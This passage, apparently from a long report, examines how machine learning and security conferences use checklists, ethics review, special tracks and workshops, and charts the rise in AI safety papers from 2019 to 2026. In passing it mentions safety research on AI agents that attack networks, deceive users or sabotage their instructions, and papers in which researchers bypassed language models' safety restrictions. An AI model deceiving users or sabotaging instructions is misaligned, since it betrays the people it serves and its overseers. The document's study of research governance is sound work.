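The PLOS ONE result probably applies fairly well to NeurIPS. Authors in the trial were in a similar position to NeurIPS authors, with a finished study, time pressure and a form to complete. The main difference is that NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper and gives it to reviewers, which should make authors somewhat more careful. If anything, the trial is a guide to what happens when a conference adds a form and changes nothing else.

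Trial registration is harder to copy in machine learning. A team can often run an experiment quietly, sometimes in an afternoon, and register it after seeing the result. Nobody can do this with a clinical trial, which has an obvious starting point, when the first patient enrols, and often takes years and a great deal of money. Registration would be more credible for machine learning work that a team cannot cheaply repeat, such as a very large training run or a study with human participants.

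The medical journals also had more power than machine learning conferences do, because they acted together and a company that wanted doctors to prescribe its drug needed to publish in them. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could adopt a common rule, but AI companies can release a model and a technical report without any conference's approval. Doctoral students have fewer alternatives, so a strict rule would constrain them more than the companies whose systems most worry safety researchers.

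Machine learning has an advantage in scale. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of papers that discuss a particular risk, a trial would need about 1,100 papers in each group. ICML received more than 20 times that number of submissions in 2026. Researchers can now use language models to read all of them, as Coakley and colleagues did with eleven years of papers. The organisers could ask a random group of authors a specific question, such as how their model could be misused, and then look for the answer in the papers with the checklists removed.

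Authors who submit several papers would still complicate such a trial. Someone who gets the question for one paper may add a similar paragraph to another paper that did not get it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning all of one person's papers to the same group would help, but co-authorship links many people's papers together. Measuring conduct would take even more work, since someone would have to inspect the data and code as well as the text.

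## Ethics review and the power to reject

Conferences can send a paper to ethics reviewers and refuse to publish it, however good the results are. This is a stronger tool than a checklist for changing how people do research, but machine learning conferences have seldom used it. One leading computer security conference went further and required an ethics section in every paper. The requirement quickly changed what authors wrote, but its effect on how they do research is much less certain.

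### From flag to decision

At NeurIPS in 2026, a reviewer flags a paper for ethics review by ticking a box on the review form. NeurIPS offers eight categories of major concern, including research on human subjects, privacy and consent, discrimination, and safety and security. Reviewers should flag only concerns that would justify rejecting the paper if they proved correct, and should not also lower their score before the ethics review. Area chairs can flag papers too.

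Ethics reviewers then read the paper and comment on it. The authors can see the comments and respond, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take them into account. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

Ethical problems can also get a paper rejected by lowering its ordinary scores. NeurIPS reserves its two highest overall scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and lists such considerations as one example of a reason to give the lowest score. If a violation is obvious, as in a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, the reviewer tells the area chair and skips the ethics review. NeurIPS treats some omissions, such as failing to discuss how others could misuse a method, like any other fixable flaw. Authors might have to revise the paper,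 or it might be rejected with encouragement to submit it to another conference. Counts of papers rejected on ethical grounds therefore probably miss some whose scores fell partly because of ethical problems.

NeurIPS can even act after publication, by revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions.

ICML and ICLR also use ethics reviewers as advisers. The program chairs at both conferences make the final decision on every paper. ICLR's code of ethics allows the conference to reject work that violates the code.

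### How often conferences reject papers on ethical grounds

In 2020, NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. It accepted 1,898 papers that year, so the new power directly affected very few authors.

Conditional acceptance may change a paper more effectively than rejection does. Authors know that their paper will be accepted if they make the required changes, and that someone will check. Reporting in the Nature journals improved under similar conditions, when editors made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. At that stage, authors can still remove a dataset or restrict access to a model, but they cannot undo having run an experiment without participants' consent.

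The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 published ethics guidelines and later a retrospective on that year's ethics reviews. According to Nishi and colleagues, the organisers conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds.

Liu and colleagues, who studied the 2021 impact statements, also read all the public ethics reviews from that year. They separated concerns covered by conference policy from those that went beyond it, and looked at how authors, ethics reviewers and ordinary reviewers responded to one another. They found both disagreement and follow-up. But NeurIPS publishes the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so readers can learn little from the public record about the cases in which ethics reviewers had the most serious objections.

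ICLR's organisers reported screening 190 flagged papers for the 2023 conference. Nishi and colleagues found that flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, about 5.6% of that year's total.

A flag does not seem to hurt a paper's chances much. Of the 2,498 papers that ICLR reviewers flagged over those five years, 1,857 (74%) were rejected or withdrawn. In 2026, about 73% of all ICLR submissions were not accepted. The comparison is rough because acceptance rates vary from year to year and flagged papers may be technically stronger or weaker than others. Still, if reviewers routinely rejected papers over ethical concerns, the gap should be larger.

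The power to reject papers may deter risky research even if conferences rarely use it, because some researchers may drop an idea when they expect trouble. Conferences would have no record of these decisions. Measuring the effect would require studying projects before submission, or comparing the work of similar researchers who face different rules.

### What authors change after a rejection

The best evidence on whether ethics review affects conduct is Nishi and colleagues' study of resubmitted ICLR papers. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, searched the reviews for the ethics flag, and then looked for later versions of the 1,857 papers that had not been accepted.

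Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of authors before submitting it again. The researchers therefore searched a large database of academic papers for variations on the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each pair, and kept 446.

For each pair, the researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted changes to consent, data access, release or oversight as changes in procedure, and changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as changes in method. If authors only added a discussion of harms or softened a claim, they classed the revision as mainly rhetorical.

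| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of the papers, the authors did not visibly change the research in response to the concern. Rhetorical changes affect only how the research is reported, though they can still help readers, for example by warning them not to use a model in hospitals.

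To learn why authors made so few changes, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. In most, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, and the others gave it a 4 or 5. In such a case, authors can improve their chances more by running the extra experiments the other reviewers want than by addressing the ethical concern.

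The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. One described adding tables and metrics. Another accepted several criticisms as fair but thought the main one was about presentation. This researcher's group removed the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. The third had rewritten the abstract and introduction, left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". None of the three described an ethics flag as a reason to redirect their research, though three people cannot represent the field.

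The study has no comparison group of resubmitted papers without flags, so nobody can say how many of the 17% with changed methods or procedures would have changed anyway. On the other hand, there are several reasons why the true effect of a flag could be larger:

- The team found later versions of only 24% of the papers that ICLR had not accepted. Authors may have abandoned some of the others because of the flag, although many rejected papers never reappear for ordinary reasons, and the most recent ones had had only months to do so.
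- The search favoured papers that resembled the original. A team that responded to a flag by rebuilding its project would have been the hardest to find.
- The study left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Their authors may have made changes while the reviewers could still influence the decision.
- Some flags needed no response. In six of the 25 histories, which the researchers had chosen for variety, the authors were already doing what the concern called for.

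Even with these gaps, the results suggest that flagging a paper and then rejecting it does not usually change the research. Hundreds of teams received a specific objection to their own project, which should be more persuasive than a general checklist question, but most resubmitted or published the work with the same methods.

### What USENIX Security's rejection figure counts

Computer security researchers have argued about ethics for longer, partly because they often experiment on systems that other people are using. In one notorious case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system project without its consent. IEEE S&P, one of the field's four leading conferences, accepted their paper in 2021. After the controversy, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, another of the four, set up ethics committees in 2022. As in machine learning,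 these committees advise the program chairs, who make the decisions.

For 2025, USENIX Security began requiring every paper to discuss ethics. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report that the rule surprised many authors and led to the rejection of over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two review cycles, mainly for lacking an ethics section.

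The organisers desk rejected these papers for breaking submission rules, before anyone had judged whether the research was ethical, so the one-in-five figure is not the share of papers that failed an ethics test. In the talk *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, Doupé (2025) quotes the program chairs' figures. They rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking submission policies of any kind, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Some of these papers may have broken rules on length, anonymity or formatting. If "mainly" means more than half, the chairs rejected at least 123 papers in the first cycle because of the ethics section.

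By a rough estimate from the same figures, the desk rejection rate fell by more than half within a few months as authors adapted. If the 245 papers rejected in the first cycle were over 20% of its submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225. The second must then have had more than 1,160, so its 105 rejections were at most about 9%.

Authors had probably learned about the rule by then, but USENIX had also made it clearer. For the second cycle, it specified a section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references and provided an extra page for ethics and open science. Authors also had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines and believed they had done the research ethically. A missing section is easy to add, so the drop in rejections is good evidence that authors learned to comply, but not that they changed their experiments.

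USENIX has since changed the rule again.

| Edition of USENIX Security | Ethics discussion | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first cycle | Required | 245 desk rejections for all rule violations |
| 2025, second cycle | Required, with a fixed title and position | 105 desk rejections for all rule violations |
| 2026 | Required, including who is affected, harms and benefits, and mitigations | Organisers could reject papers that did not comply |
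| 2027 | Strongly encouraged, in an appendix | Organisers may ask for more information and can still reject unethical research |

For 2027, USENIX expects most papers to need only limited ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on research with new or substantial risks. It does not explain why it dropped the ethics requirement. It kept the requirement that is easier to verify, a compulsory open science appendix in which authors must provide their code and data or explain why they cannot. Authors who can share these publicly must do so before USENIX publishes the paper, and a committee will check that they have.

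USENIX Security 2027 is a useful test of whether the mandates had a lasting effect. If authors continue to write careful ethics sections without having to, two years of mandates may have changed their habits. If most of the sections disappear, as most impact statements did when NeurIPS made them optional in 2021, authors were probably writing them to avoid desk rejection. It is too early to tell, since the first acceptances under the new rule were due to be announced on 3 December 2026.

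### Reflection and formal compliance

Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers, which is the kind of lasting influence that supporters of impact statements hoped for.

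According to one interviewee, the worst problems tend to occur in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to their work, which is a good reason to include everyone. A voluntary section would miss those authors. An ethics committee that sees only flagged papers would also miss them if technical reviewers overlook the problem. One interviewee suggested that the committee also check a random sample of papers.

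Other interviewees described the superficial compliance that critics expect. Two junior researchers had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A program chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement, mainly because of the desk rejections. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones.

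Both responses are clearly real, but 20 interviews cannot show which is more common. People who volunteer to discuss ethics probably care more about it than their colleagues do, and may exaggerate how much they reflect on it. The researchers also did not compare the quality of ethics sections, or of the research itself, before and after the mandate. They measured only how many papers mentioned ethics, and only through 2024, when 28.3% of papers at USENIX Security did.

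An ethics section may help a paper's readers even if it did nothing for the project it describes. Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, interviewed 16 members of a European group that studies how the internet works, often by scanning very large numbers of machines. The interviewees said that mentors and the ethics sections of papers at leading conferences gave them more practical guidance than formal guidelines did, even though many of those sections were inconsistent or written for show. A newcomer can learn from a good section how slowly to scan a network, or how to give its operators a way to complain.

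Researchers can recognise a risk without reducing it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers introducing AI agents that break into computer systems. Their authors acknowledged in 57% of the papers that criminals could misuse the work, but reported a concrete measure to prevent this in only 15%. In 91%, however, they described safeguards for their own experiments, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. In nine papers, researchers had bypassed a language model's safety restrictions, and none of them reported telling the company that made the model.

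These papers provide a baseline, but they cannot show whether a mandate works, because most came out before the 2026 ethics rules and some had never been through conference review. If Happe and Cito repeated the exercise with papers written under the new rules, a rise in acknowledged risks alone would suggest better reporting, while a rise in gated releases or in warnings to model developers would be evidence of better conduct.

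Strict ethics review could also hold back AI safety research. To study whether an AI agent can attack a network or deceive its users, researchers often have to build one that does, and a reviewer can reasonably flag the paper. Reviewers are less likely to flag a paper on cheaper training methods, since ICML lets authors leave aside speculative risks from general-purpose work. Unless reviewers weigh the protective value of safety research against its risks, enforcement could lower its chance of acceptance relative to other work.

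### Inconsistent judgments and second attempts

Nearly all the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted conferences to keep the right to reject unethical work, but they complained that conferences use it inconsistently. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds by one of the four leading conferences and accepted by another. Half said that guidelines changed from year to year even at the same conference.

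The written rules differ too. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers over ethics, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required every paper to include a titled ethics section. Two others gave authors just a sentence or two of instructions. A paper that meets one conference's requirements could therefore fail to meet another's.

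Even with identical rules, a new group of reviewers might miss the problem. If each of four reviewers independently has a one in five chance of flagging a particular concern, the chance that none of them flags it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These numbers are invented, but a low chance per reviewer fits the finding that usually only one member of a panel raised the concern. Authors can therefore resubmit to an equally strict conference and still have a fair chance of escaping the objection.

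Nobody has measured how often authors choose a venue to avoid ethics review. Nishi and colleagues found that flagged papers often reappear, but did not count how many went to another conference or ask whether its ethics rules had influenced the choice. Researchers usually submit rejected papers elsewhere anyway, so a change of venue alone would not be evidence that they were avoiding ethics review.

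Two of the security researchers in the interviews dismissed this worry, arguing that a paper published at a lesser conference has "basically no impact". Their argument is less reassuring in machine learning, where authors can move between three conferences of similar standing. In 2026, the NeurIPS deadline came six days after ICML planned to notify authors. That gave a team time to revise its introduction and resubmit, but hardly enough to collect its data again with proper consent.

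A single ethics board for all the leading conferences would reduce the inconsistency. The security researchers rated the idea 4.0 out of 5 on average, though Hantke and colleagues had told them to ignore feasibility. Several doubted that conferences with separate management and tight schedules could run a joint board.

Nishi and colleagues make a less ambitious proposal, under which authors would confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without telling the ordinary reviewers, so that one reviewer's mistake would not count against the paper at later conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would all have to ask about earlier flags, because otherwise authors could avoid the question by submitting to a conference that did not ask.

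## Special tracks and separate categories of paper

Checklists, impact statements and ethics reviews apply to papers on any subject, so they give few researchers a reason to choose one subject over another. A track can encourage one kind of work because it has its own call for papers and review form, and often its own reviewers. Organisers can use these to make that work easier to publish without changing the rest of the conference.

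The best-documented special track is for work on data rather than safety. Before 2021, NeurIPS accepted about 15 papers a year that mainly introduced a dataset or compared algorithms across many datasets. It then opened a track for such work, which accepted 174 papers in its first year and nearly 500 a year by 2025. But many of these papers might have been published elsewhere without the track, so we can't tell from their number how many researchers changed what they study.

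### What a track can offer

A special track can change both parts of the expected reward in the earlier model of topic choice. Suitable criteria and reviewers who know the subject can raise the chance of acceptance, and reserved talks or prizes can raise the value of an accepted paper. That value still depends on whether employers treat a track paper as a full conference paper.

In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung explained why dataset papers had been hard to publish. Reviewers followed guidelines written for algorithms. Authors had to stay anonymous, which is often impossible when the data are on a laboratory's public website. Papers reporting a record score on a popular dataset were also easier to publish than those testing on less familiar, more realistic data.

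The new track let reviewers see authors' names. Authors had to document how they had collected their data, how others could use it responsibly, and who would maintain it. The track also welcomed audits of existing datasets, even when the audit contained no new algorithm.

Some safety research has the same difficulty. A paper showing that a model deceives its users under certain conditions may offer no new method, and a reviewer who expects one can give it a low score for originality.

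A track that only brings papers more attention does less to steer research. NeurIPS (2026) also runs a journal track for 88 papers that three journals had already accepted. Presenting these papers at the conference gives them a larger audience, but it does not help work that the journals' reviewers undervalue too.

### Submissions and standing

The figures in the first two rows of the table come from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) and NeurIPS (2022). Those in the third row come from *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024). For 2024 and 2025, the submission figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The figures for accepted papers come from a listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and from *Croissant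 Baker* (2026), a paper about software that describes datasets.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 33% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 497 | 25% |

The main track accepted about 26% of papers in both 2021 and 2022, according to Paper Copilot's *neurips 2022 statistics*. The new track's initial rate was ten points higher, but the gap had closed by 2024. The new track's chairs say they deliberately aligned its standards with the main track's.

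Suppose a paper takes the same work and has the average chance of acceptance in either track. In 2021, the main track accepted 25.6% of submissions and the datasets track accepted 36.0%, so the datasets track was the better choice if employers valued its papers at more than 71% of a main-track paper (25.6 ÷ 36.0). By 2025, when the main track accepted 24.5% according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the threshold had risen to 98%. The threshold was probably lower for real dataset papers, since their chances in the main track had been poor.

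Submissions kept rising even as the advantage in acceptance disappeared, perhaps partly because track papers had gained standing. The track's 2021 papers appeared in separate proceedings, but from 2022 its papers appeared in the main proceedings, and NeurIPS mixed the two kinds of paper in its poster sessions. The track also gave its own best-paper awards every year from 2021 to 2024.

Authors still seem to worry about status. In April 2026, the first question in the track's FAQ was whether its papers appear in "exactly the same proceedings" as main-track papers, and NeurIPS (2026) answered that they do.

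Prizes reserved for one track cannot show how its papers compare with the conference's other papers. Citations would be a better test if the papers compared were from the same year and on similar subjects, since a popular dataset can collect citations from everyone who uses it. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

### New work or moved work

Most of the rise in dataset and benchmark papers' share of NeurIPS came in 2021, the new track's first year. NeurIPS used to accept about 15 such papers a year, which would have been less than 1% of its 2020 total. The new track supplied 6.9% of the papers accepted across the two tracks in 2021. Its share fell to 5.8% in 2022, when authors had one deadline instead of two, and reached 8.6% in 2025.

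NeurIPS announced the track in 2021 with deadlines on 4 June and 23 August, which left at most eight months to build a dataset from nothing. Some teams may have managed it, but the timing suggests that much of the work was already under way. Many teams probably had a dataset they would otherwise have sent to a journal or another conference, or published as a minor part of a paper about a method.

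The later growth could include more new work, because by then researchers had had time to plan for the track. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) counted 73 papers with new datasets in 2021, 85 in 2022 and 193 in 2023. The organisers' rough labels give a higher figure for 2021, so the exact growth depends on what counts as a dataset paper.

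Large language models became popular over the same period, which created demand for ways to test them. The organisers estimated that about 8% of the track's papers in 2022 were on language processing. In 2025, authors put 165 of the 497 papers (33%) under language or language models. The categories are not identical, but the increase is large, and the track's rules do not explain it. NeurIPS had made room for work on data, and researchers used much of it for work on language models, which were also attracting researchers elsewhere.

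*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, and found that ICML and ICLR accepted relatively few dataset and benchmark papers. This is consistent with the NeurIPS track having made a difference, but it doesn't show whether the track led to new work or attracted papers that would have been published elsewhere. A drop in dataset papers at ICML when NeurIPS opened its track would indicate that authors had moved, while a faster rise than before in the total across all conferences and journals would suggest that some of the work was new. No published study appears to have made either comparison, or to have followed individual authors from before the track to after it.

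In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track to Evaluations and Datasets and widened it to cover the study of how researchers test AI systems. NeurIPS said the track would now suit some work that authors had previously sent to the main track. One example it gave was *Fairness Through Awareness*, an influential 2011 paper that defined a measure of fairness and gave an algorithm for improving it. An increase in the track's papers in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that more people had taken up evaluation.

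### Documentation and data hosting

The track could have changed how authors describe and release their data, whether or not it created new work. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the track with about 4,000 from two journals that publish datasets. Software based on a language model searched each paper for particular kinds of information.

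| Papers that discuss | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data apply | 65% | 8% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 58% | 12% |
| Plans for maintaining the data | 54% | 0.4% |

NeurIPS had asked authors about these matters. The journals' guidelines covered others, such as how people might reuse the data, and journal authors usually addressed those. But many journal datasets come from the natural sciences, where social bias matters less, so the track's rules cannot explain the whole difference.

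Documentation within the track did not clearly improve from year to year. Wu and colleagues looked for datasheets, standard questionnaires about how a dataset was made and should be used, and found them in 48% of papers in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. Only 40% of the papers they reviewed discussed ethics, harms or broader impacts. Bhardwaj and colleagues graded 30 datasets on 18 points, and the median share that met the minimum standard fell from 78% to 61% over the same years. With ten datasets a year, that fall may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that stricter requirements were working.

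In 2025, NeurIPS began requiring authors to host data on a lasting public site and supply a machine-readable description in the Croissant format. *Croissant Baker* reports that 426 of the 497 accepted papers had a description that software could retrieve. Of the 425 papers with a public address for their data, 423 had such a description. Compliance was easy because sites such as Hugging Face can generate the file automatically.

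The hosting rule probably changed what researchers did as well as what they reported. Among the 238 papers from 2021 to 2023 that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 44 used personal or laboratory websites, 32 used Google Drive, and 28 used Hugging Face or Kaggle, another data-sharing site. At most 17% used established platforms of the kind NeurIPS later favoured, even counting every institutional archive. NeurIPS reports that over 80% of accepted papers used one of four such platforms in 2025. Hugging Face was already becoming more popular, but such a large change in so short a time is hard to explain without the rule.

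The same file has an optional extension covering bias, sensitive content and data collection, but authors made very little use of it. NeurIPS then made this information compulsory for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). The 2026 track also requires working code at submission when a paper's main contribution is a reusable tool, whereas the main track only encourages code sharing. Organisers can set such a rule in a specialised track without imposing it on theorists.

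### Safety tracks and workshops

AAAI has come closest to creating a safety track. It introduced a special track on safe and robust AI for its 2023 meeting and one on AI alignment for 2025. These tracks test the idea more directly than the NeurIPS datasets track does, but counting their papers would also leave it unclear how much of the work was new and how much had moved from elsewhere. Robustness was an established subject long before 2023, so many of the papers in a safety track could be ones that AAAI would otherwise have reviewed in its main programme.

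NeurIPS has no safety track, and safety is no longer on its subject list. Authors can still submit safety papers, because the list is explicitly incomplete and NeurIPS welcomes work outside the listed categories. Listing a subject does little by itself; for example, "Data-centric aspects of AI" is on the list, yet NeurIPS thought work on data needed its own reviewers and criteria.

The Evaluations and Datasets track now suits some safety research. Its definition of evaluation includes auditing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Reviewers should count exposing a failure as an original contribution, and papers do not have to outperform earlier work. A study of how often an AI agent sabotages its instructions would fit the track well, but a new training method to prevent the sabotage would normally have to go to the main track.

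Workshops are the easiest way to give a subject a place at a conference. They are one-day meetings attached to the main event, and their organisers choose the speakers and issue their own call for papers. For December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. Only one of the 48 workshops in Sydney, the third edition of a workshop on AI agents, has "safety" in its title. Others cover related work, including interpretability, agent verification and trustworthy evaluation, and one in Paris covers language model security.

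A workshop can bring a new field's researchers together and help them find collaborators. But workshop papers usually stay out of the conference proceedings, so a doctoral student gains less from them than from main-track papers. Organisers also have to compete for a place again each year. Reviewers consider a proposal's likely impact, and the selection committee tries to balance research areas, but safety is not guaranteed a workshop.

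### Replications, position papers and negative results

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers repeat other people's experiments, has used several of these arrangements. It began in 2018 and ran mainly as workshops. In 2022 and 2023, its authors could present posters at NeurIPS through the journal track. The challenge held its own conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an experimental NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes this history as a series of stronger incentives.

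The new track accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December, according to MLRC (2026). The datasets track had more than ten times as many in its first year. This may be because many researchers already made datasets for their own work and could turn them into papers, while few already had a careful replication to submit. The Evaluations and Datasets track also accepts studies that reproduce earlier evaluations, so the two tracks compete for some of the same papers. Offering a track does not guarantee that many people will use it. A safety track would have less trouble attracting papers in areas such as interpretability, where many people already work, than in areas with few researchers.

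Position papers argue for a view instead of mainly reporting a new method or result. ICML opened a track for them in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. These tracks could help safety researchers who want to discuss systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be studied in experiments. They also suit proposals to change the field's rules. Winata and colleagues, for instance, argued in a position paper that conferences should grade datasets with detailed scoring guides.

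Arguments take little effort to produce, however, and language models have reduced that effort further. For 2026, NeurIPS required position papers to be substantially human-written, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes (NeurIPS, 2026). A track that requires a dataset or working code is harder to flood with quickly written submissions. A position paper can also persuade people to work on a risk without contributing any of that work, and employers may value it less than new results.

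NeurIPS tried a milder alternative to tracks in 2026 by asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types:

- general
- theory
- use-inspired, for work designed around a real application
- concept and feasibility, for bold ideas that one paper cannot fully test
- negative results

Reviewers use the same form for all five categories but interpret the criteria differently for each. A safety researcher who shows that a popular alignment method fails could choose "negative results", and reviewers would then be less likely to ask why the paper has no better method. But NeurIPS sets a high bar for significance and originality in this category, and authors cannot change their choice after submitting. Papers in the category also have no separate pool of reviewers.

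Contribution types are less likely than special tracks to give papers a lower status, because every paper stays in the main track. But they make success harder to judge, because authors choose their own type. A low acceptance rate for negative results might mean that reviewers dislike them or that authors with weak results chose the label. Organisers could learn more by giving the special instructions to a random half of reviewers and the general ones to the other half.

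### Second-class status or competent reviewers

Employers may take a separate track as a sign that its papers could not compete with the rest. In 2021 the NeurIPS datasets track had a higher acceptance rate and its own proceedings, and a sceptical hiring committee could have held both against it. NeurIPS ended the separate proceedings after one year and the difference in acceptance rates after three, so a track can start apart from the main programme and join it later. But when the chairs tightened the standards, the track lost its higher acceptance rate, which had been one of its incentives.

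Separation could also make main-track reviewers less receptive to safety work. If NeurIPS had a safety track, a main-track reviewer might say that a paper on a safer training method belongs there instead. Researchers who build the most capable systems might then see less safety work. Mixed poster sessions, which NeurIPS has used for datasets since 2022, reduce this risk but do not stop reviewers from redirecting papers.

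The main expected benefit of a special track is better reviewing, which the datasets track has only partly delivered. In a NeurIPS survey, 58% of the 851 authors who replied agreed that the new hosting and metadata rules had made reviews fairer or more thorough. They were surveyed after learning the 2025 decisions, so some answers may reflect whether the author's paper was accepted. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 11% had not looked at the data directly. The track had 2,680 reviewers but too few who understood both data and specialised subjects such as medicine.

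Even competent reviewers may disagree about what matters. The 2025 chairs observed that dataset papers are seldom simply wrong, and that a dataset for a small field may be as valuable as one for a popular problem, so scores were high and close together. The chairs had senior area chairs rank the papers in their batches and explain the merits of any that scored below the track's average. A safety track would probably need a similar process, because its reviewers could agree that an experiment was sound and still disagree about whether the risk was real.

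Specialist conferences take separation further. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that began in 2018, brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. SaTML, which began in 2023, covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. At either one, authors can expect reviewers who take the subject seriously, and they don't have to persuade a general audience that it belongs. But a paper at these conferences is a weaker credential in the wider field. For example, someone who had published only at FAccT would not have qualified to review for ICLR in 2026.

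Ideas from a specialist conference can still reach the larger ones. When NeurIPS opened its datasets track, it suggested several ways to document data, including an accountability framework that Hutchinson and colleagues had published at FAccT earlier that year. In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues presented at FAccT a method for grading datasets. They then used it to assess datasets in the NeurIPS track and published the results in that track, where the datasets' creators were more likely to read them.

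## How the share and standing of safety research changed from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, about one in 300 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS was about AI safety. By 2026 it was one in 12, even though none of the three conferences had a safety track. Nearly all the growth came after 2022, when language models came into wide use. Very little came in the first two years after NeurIPS introduced the impact statement.

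### Two counts of safety papers

The longest record covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
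|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew a lot, but that explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. The missing NeurIPS papers probably matter little too, because safety has had a similar share at all three conferences.

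The early figures are less reliable than the later ones. If the model wrongly labelled one paper in 500 as safety research, those errors would account for seven of the 26 safety papers in 2020, but only 24 of the 999 in 2026.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same growth in 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They added AAAI, three language processing conferences and three ethics conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at about 5–7% throughout, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

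In a first pass, the researchers kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. In a second, they used a model with longer instructions to rate how central the subject was to each paper, and dropped papers that treated it as a side issue. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from another company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass, and 85% of the time on whether the subject was central enough. The 85% overstates how reliable the labels are, because most papers passed that test and even careless labeling would often match by chance. One of the researchers then read the 131 cases where the models disagreed on any of the main labels, and sided with the original label in 96.

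The two counts support each other less than two independent counts would. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of the papers in the ten-conference count. Both teams also used DeepSeek models to sort papers into nearly the same four classes, so the models could easily make the same mistakes.

Neither count covers the body of the paper, so authors could not have raised the totals by discussing catastrophic risk in an impact statement, though they could have by mentioning safety in the abstract.

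### What a wider definition changes

In both counts, safety means only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also included general work on explaining what models do and on robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its inputs change or someone tampers with them. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 terms and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. That left 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two.

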